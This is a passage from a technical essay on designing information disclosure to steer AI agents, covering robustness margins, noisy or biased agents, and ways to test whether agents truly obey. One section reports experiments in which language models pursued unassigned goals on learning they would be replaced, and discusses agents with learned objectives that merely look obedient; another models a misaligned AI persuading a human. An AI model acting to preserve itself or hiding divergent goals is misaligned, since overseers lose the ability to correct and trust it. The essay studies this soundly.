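The right margin depends on how wrong the principal might be about the cost of working. Suppose that cost is equally likely to be anything from 0.5 to 0.7. At $q = 2/3$, an agent told to work obeys only half the time, so an average of 0.83 agents work. At $q = 3/7$, agents obey at every possible cost, and the average rises to 1.43. No other value of $q$ gives a higher average, so in this example the principal should leave enough margin for agents to obey even if the cost is 0.7.

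A simple way to add margin is to mix the optimal rule with full disclosure. The agents must not know which rule produced their message. In the role example, using the optimal rule three quarters of the time and full disclosure otherwise gives $q = \tfrac34 \times \tfrac23 = \tfrac12$. Wu and colleagues mix rules this way in multi-step tasks, and the principal's loss is proportional to the possible error in the prior. *Information Design with Unknown Prior* (2024) extends this kind of fix to any rule that satisfies the obedience constraints, optimal or not.

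### Which errors a margin covers

Dütting and colleagues call a recommendation $\varepsilon$-obedient if, for every alternative $a'$,

$$\sum_s \mu(s)\,\varphi(a \mid s)\,\bigl[u(a,s) - u(a',s)\bigr] \;\ge\; -\varepsilon$$

where $\mu$ is the agent's own prior. The definition suits errors in that prior, since a small error in $\mu$ breaks the constraint only slightly. But it doesn't tell us whether the agent will obey. At $q = 0.7$, the recommendation to work is 0.01-obedient. Agents that overlook a loss this small give the principal 1.7 workers, and agents that notice it give it none.

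Yang and Zhang instead assume that the agent may take any action whose expected payoff is less than $\delta$ below the best, and the principal plans for the worst of these. This covers small mistakes of any cause. In the role example, the principal can then guarantee $1/(0.6 + \delta)$ workers, so $q = 1/2$ is the best rule when $\delta = 1/15$.

With such agents, messages that only name an action may no longer be enough. In Yang and Zhang's example, the state is almost always 0 or 1, and the principal and the agent both get 1 if the agent's action matches it. In a third, very rare state, both get 0 whatever the agent does. If the principal has only two messages, the rare state has to share a message with one of the other states. The best action after that message is then worth slightly less than 1, so an agent with a tolerance of 1 may take the wrong action. Adding a third message for the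 rare state removes the problem and doubles the principal's guaranteed payoff. But a tolerance of 1 is as large as the highest payoff in the game, so the example is little guide to how much the principal would lose by only naming actions to more careful agents.

The principal's loss also depends on whether the agent stays within its tolerance $\delta$ every time or only on average. Lin and Chen (2024), in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, prove that the loss is at most proportional to $\delta$ in the first case but can grow like $\sqrt{\delta}$ in the second. The second case includes learning agents, such as the employer whose average regret of 0.01 could lower the professor's payoff by about 0.15. If the employer never gives up more than 0.01 after any letter, the professor loses only about 0.007.

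Feng, Ho and Tang (2022), in *Rationality-Robust Information Design*, model noisy choice. If working is better by $\Delta$, the agent works with probability $1/(1 + e^{-\beta\Delta})$, where a higher $\beta$ means less noise. This resembles a language model that samples its answers, or a policy that still explores. When one option is better by 0.1, an agent with $\beta = 50$ picks it 99% of the time and an agent with $\beta = 10$ picks it 73% of the time. Applied to the role example, the formula gives these averages:

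| $q$ | Workers, no noise | Workers, $\beta = 50$ | Workers, $\beta = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 1.67 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 1/2 | 1.5 | 1.45 | 0.99 |
| 1/4 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.10 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

With $\beta = 50$, the best $q$ is about 1/2, and with $\beta = 10$ it is about 1/4. Feng and colleagues prove more generally that if the agent has two actions and the principal's payoff does not depend on the state, the principal should reveal more to a noisier agent.

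Under the same conditions, a principal that knows nothing about the noise can still get at least half of the best possible payoff by using the optimal rule for a rational agent and revealing the exact state whenever it doesn't recommend acting. The extra detail wouldn't change a rational agent's choice, but a noisy agent sometimes acts after mildly bad news, and it would do so less often if the principal didn't distinguish mildly bad news from very bad news. If the principal's payoff depends on the state, no rule guarantees any fixed share of the best possible payoff.

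*Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (de Clippel and Zhang, 2020) studies agents who make errors in updating. In many of its cases, the agent's belief is a fixed distortion of the correct posterior. If the principal knows the distortion, it can redraw the payoff graph and find the concave envelope as before. If the principal knows only that the agent's belief lies within $\varepsilon$ of the correct one, it should raise the threshold for acting by $\varepsilon$. De Clippel and Zhang call the textbook rule "very risky" for a prosecutor who doubts that the judge updates correctly.

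In the role example, the expected gain from working rises one for one with the probability the agent assigns to being critical, so a margin of 1/15 covers errors of up to 1/15 in that probability. For example, it covers an agent whose belief moves only 60% of the way from the prior to the correct posterior. After a recommendation to work, that agent thinks it is critical with probability 0.6 instead of 2/3.

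### When the agent has learned a different objective

All of these models assume that the principal roughly knows what the agent wants. But a trained agent may have learned an objective that differs from its training reward. A principal that uses the training reward would then write the obedience constraint with the wrong payoffs.

A margin helps if the learned payoffs are close to the assigned ones. Suppose an agent learned to avoid long computations and so treats the cost of working as 0.65 instead of 0.6. It still obeys at $q = 1/2$, but not at $q = 0.6$. If it treats the cost as above 1, it won't work even under full disclosure. An agent may also come to value compliance itself. If following a recommendation is worth an extra 0.2 to it, it works even when the principal always says "work" and the message carries no information. The principal would see perfect obedience and might wrongly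 attribute it to its disclosure rule.

Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) argue in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* that designers should expect such differences. They cite experiments in which language models pursued goals that nobody had assigned, for instance when a model learned that its developers were about to replace it. The experimenters created these conflicts deliberately, so the results show that such goals can appear, but not how often they do in ordinary tasks. Rauba and colleagues worry mainly about agents that know more than their supervisor, whereas here only the principal knows the roles. But both problems can occur together, since an agent that doesn't know its role may still know its own aims better than the principal does.

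The principal should therefore measure an agent's payoffs instead of assuming them, especially for a model like Claude Fable 5, which often gave up payoff to help a teammate in Malenfant's experiment.

### What persuaded agents keep

Steering agents by choosing what they learn can look like manipulation, even if every message is true. The usual defence is that a rational agent that knows how the messages are chosen does at least as well on average as it would with no messages, though it may gain very little.

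Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, calculate how much a persuaded party can gain from a misaligned AI. In their model, the AI knows a string of $n$ bits and a human has to guess them. The human gets a point for each correct guess, and the AI gets a point each time the human guesses 1. Let $R_0$ be the human's expected score without any message. They prove that when the AI chooses its messages by a rule that is optimal for itself, the human's expected score is at most $(n + R_0)/2$.

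Persuasion therefore removes at most half of the mistakes the human would make alone, and the score rises by at most 50%. If the bits are independent, the human gains nothing. The largest rise in score that Yachbes and Tardos found is about 26% (a factor of 39/31), in a six-bit example.

In the proof, a guess of 1 earns both the AI and the human a point if the bit is 1, but only the AI a point if the bit is 0. Their combined score is therefore at most $n$ plus the number of ones. The AI can always secure a fairly high score by drawing a second string from the same prior and showing the human both without saying which is real, because the human is then willing to guess 1 wherever either string has a 1. An optimal rule gives the AI at least that score, which limits how much the human can score.

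These results cover one receiver and one kind of task, but the agents in the role example are in a similar position. They gain nothing from the optimal rule, so they benefit only if the principal leaves a margin.

An agent that is hard to persuade can do better than a rational one. De Clippel and Zhang show this for a customer biased against a product, who benefits because the seller has to recommend it more selectively. Similarly, the employer that only half trusts the professor earns 1/6 per student, because the professor has to make the letters more honest, while a fully trusting employer earns nothing.

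*Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (2026) proves that persuasion never leaves its biased receiver worse off than if the sender had said nothing. The same is true of any agent whose belief moves in the right direction but not far enough. The gain from switching actions is linear in the belief, so if switching looks worthwhile after a partial move from the prior, it is also worthwhile at the correct posterior. An agent that overreacts, however, can end up worse off. At $q = 0.8$, an agent told to work is critical with probability 0.56. If it believes the probability is 0.6 or more, it works and loses 0.04 on average each time.

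The claim that agents still gain therefore depends on their being able to refuse. If they follow every recommendation, the principal can raise $q$ to 1, and the agents' combined payoff falls to −0.2. To call its rule harmless, a principal needs evidence that the agents would stop obeying if the constraint failed. Even that evidence is not enough when several agents' actions affect each other, because information can leave all of them worse off.

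### Testing obedience

A high compliance rate has several possible explanations, and a designer can distinguish them in four steps. The figures below are for the role example at $q = 1/2$.

To estimate the gain from each deviation, the designer stops all training and runs the system many times. After each message, it makes the agent take each alternative action in a random share of cases and compares the average payoffs, including later rewards if the task continues. This measures the margin given how the other agents really behave, so errors in the principal's model of the prior, the assigned payoffs or the partners' obedience don't affect the estimate. Detecting a margin of 1/15 with 90% probability takes about 430 trials of working after "work" (in a one-sided test at the 5% level), and detecting a margin of 0.025 takes about 3,200. A larger margin is thus both safer and easier to verify.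 The designer can also combine the smallest measured margin with a bound on the agent's regret to limit how often the agent could be disobeying.

**The designer also trains a best response against the frozen system.** The first step tries only deviations from situations that the current agents reach, so this step trains a new agent on the same reward while the principal and the other agents stay fixed. An obedient agent earns 0.05 per round on average. If the new agent earns more, obedience is not a best response. The new agent may have found a profitable sequence of moves, or the messages may reveal more than the designer intended. For example, the principal may write longer messages to the critical agent. An agent that could work out its role would earn 0.2. If the new agent does not earn more, that is weaker evidence that obedience is a best response, because training can get stuck. The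 designer should therefore repeat the training from several starting points.

One test of obedience varies the payoffs and keeps the wording fixed. Suppose an agent told to work is critical with probability 2/3. Given the same recommendation, it should work if the cost is 0.6 and rest if the cost is 0.7. The designer must tell the agent the new cost in its input or continue training it at that cost. If the agent then switches as predicted, it isn't simply following instructions. By trying many costs, the designer can find the point at which the agent switches and use it in place of the assigned cost in the obedience constraint. Since wording can shift beliefs, a second test keeps the payoffs fixed and replaces "work" with a neutral symbol whose meaning the agent knows.

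**One test is to let the agents compare messages.** Agents that see two "work" messages should both rest, so the average number of workers should fall from 1.5 to 0.5. If it stays at 1.5, the agents are not using what the messages imply about their roles. If it falls, the principal learns how much it would lose from a leak. One of Haghtalab and colleagues' two definitions of robustness similarly measures how much the principal loses when agents respond to whatever they see.

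The next table shows the average number of workers that four kinds of agent would produce. Messages are private except in the last column.

| Agent | Cost 0.6 | Cost 0.7 | Cost 0.8 | Cost 0.6, messages compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizes the assigned payoff | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Treats the cost as 0.05 lower than it is | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Follows every recommendation | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
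| Ignores messages and acts on the prior | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first three agents behave identically at the original cost. Raising the cost to 0.7 reveals that the second agent has a different objective, but it still behaves like an agent that follows orders until the cost reaches 0.8 or the agents compare messages. Real agents will switch less sharply, as the buyers in Galat and Rizoiu's market did, so the designer should test several costs on both sides of the threshold. The designer also has to repeat the tests after any further training, because it can change any of these results.
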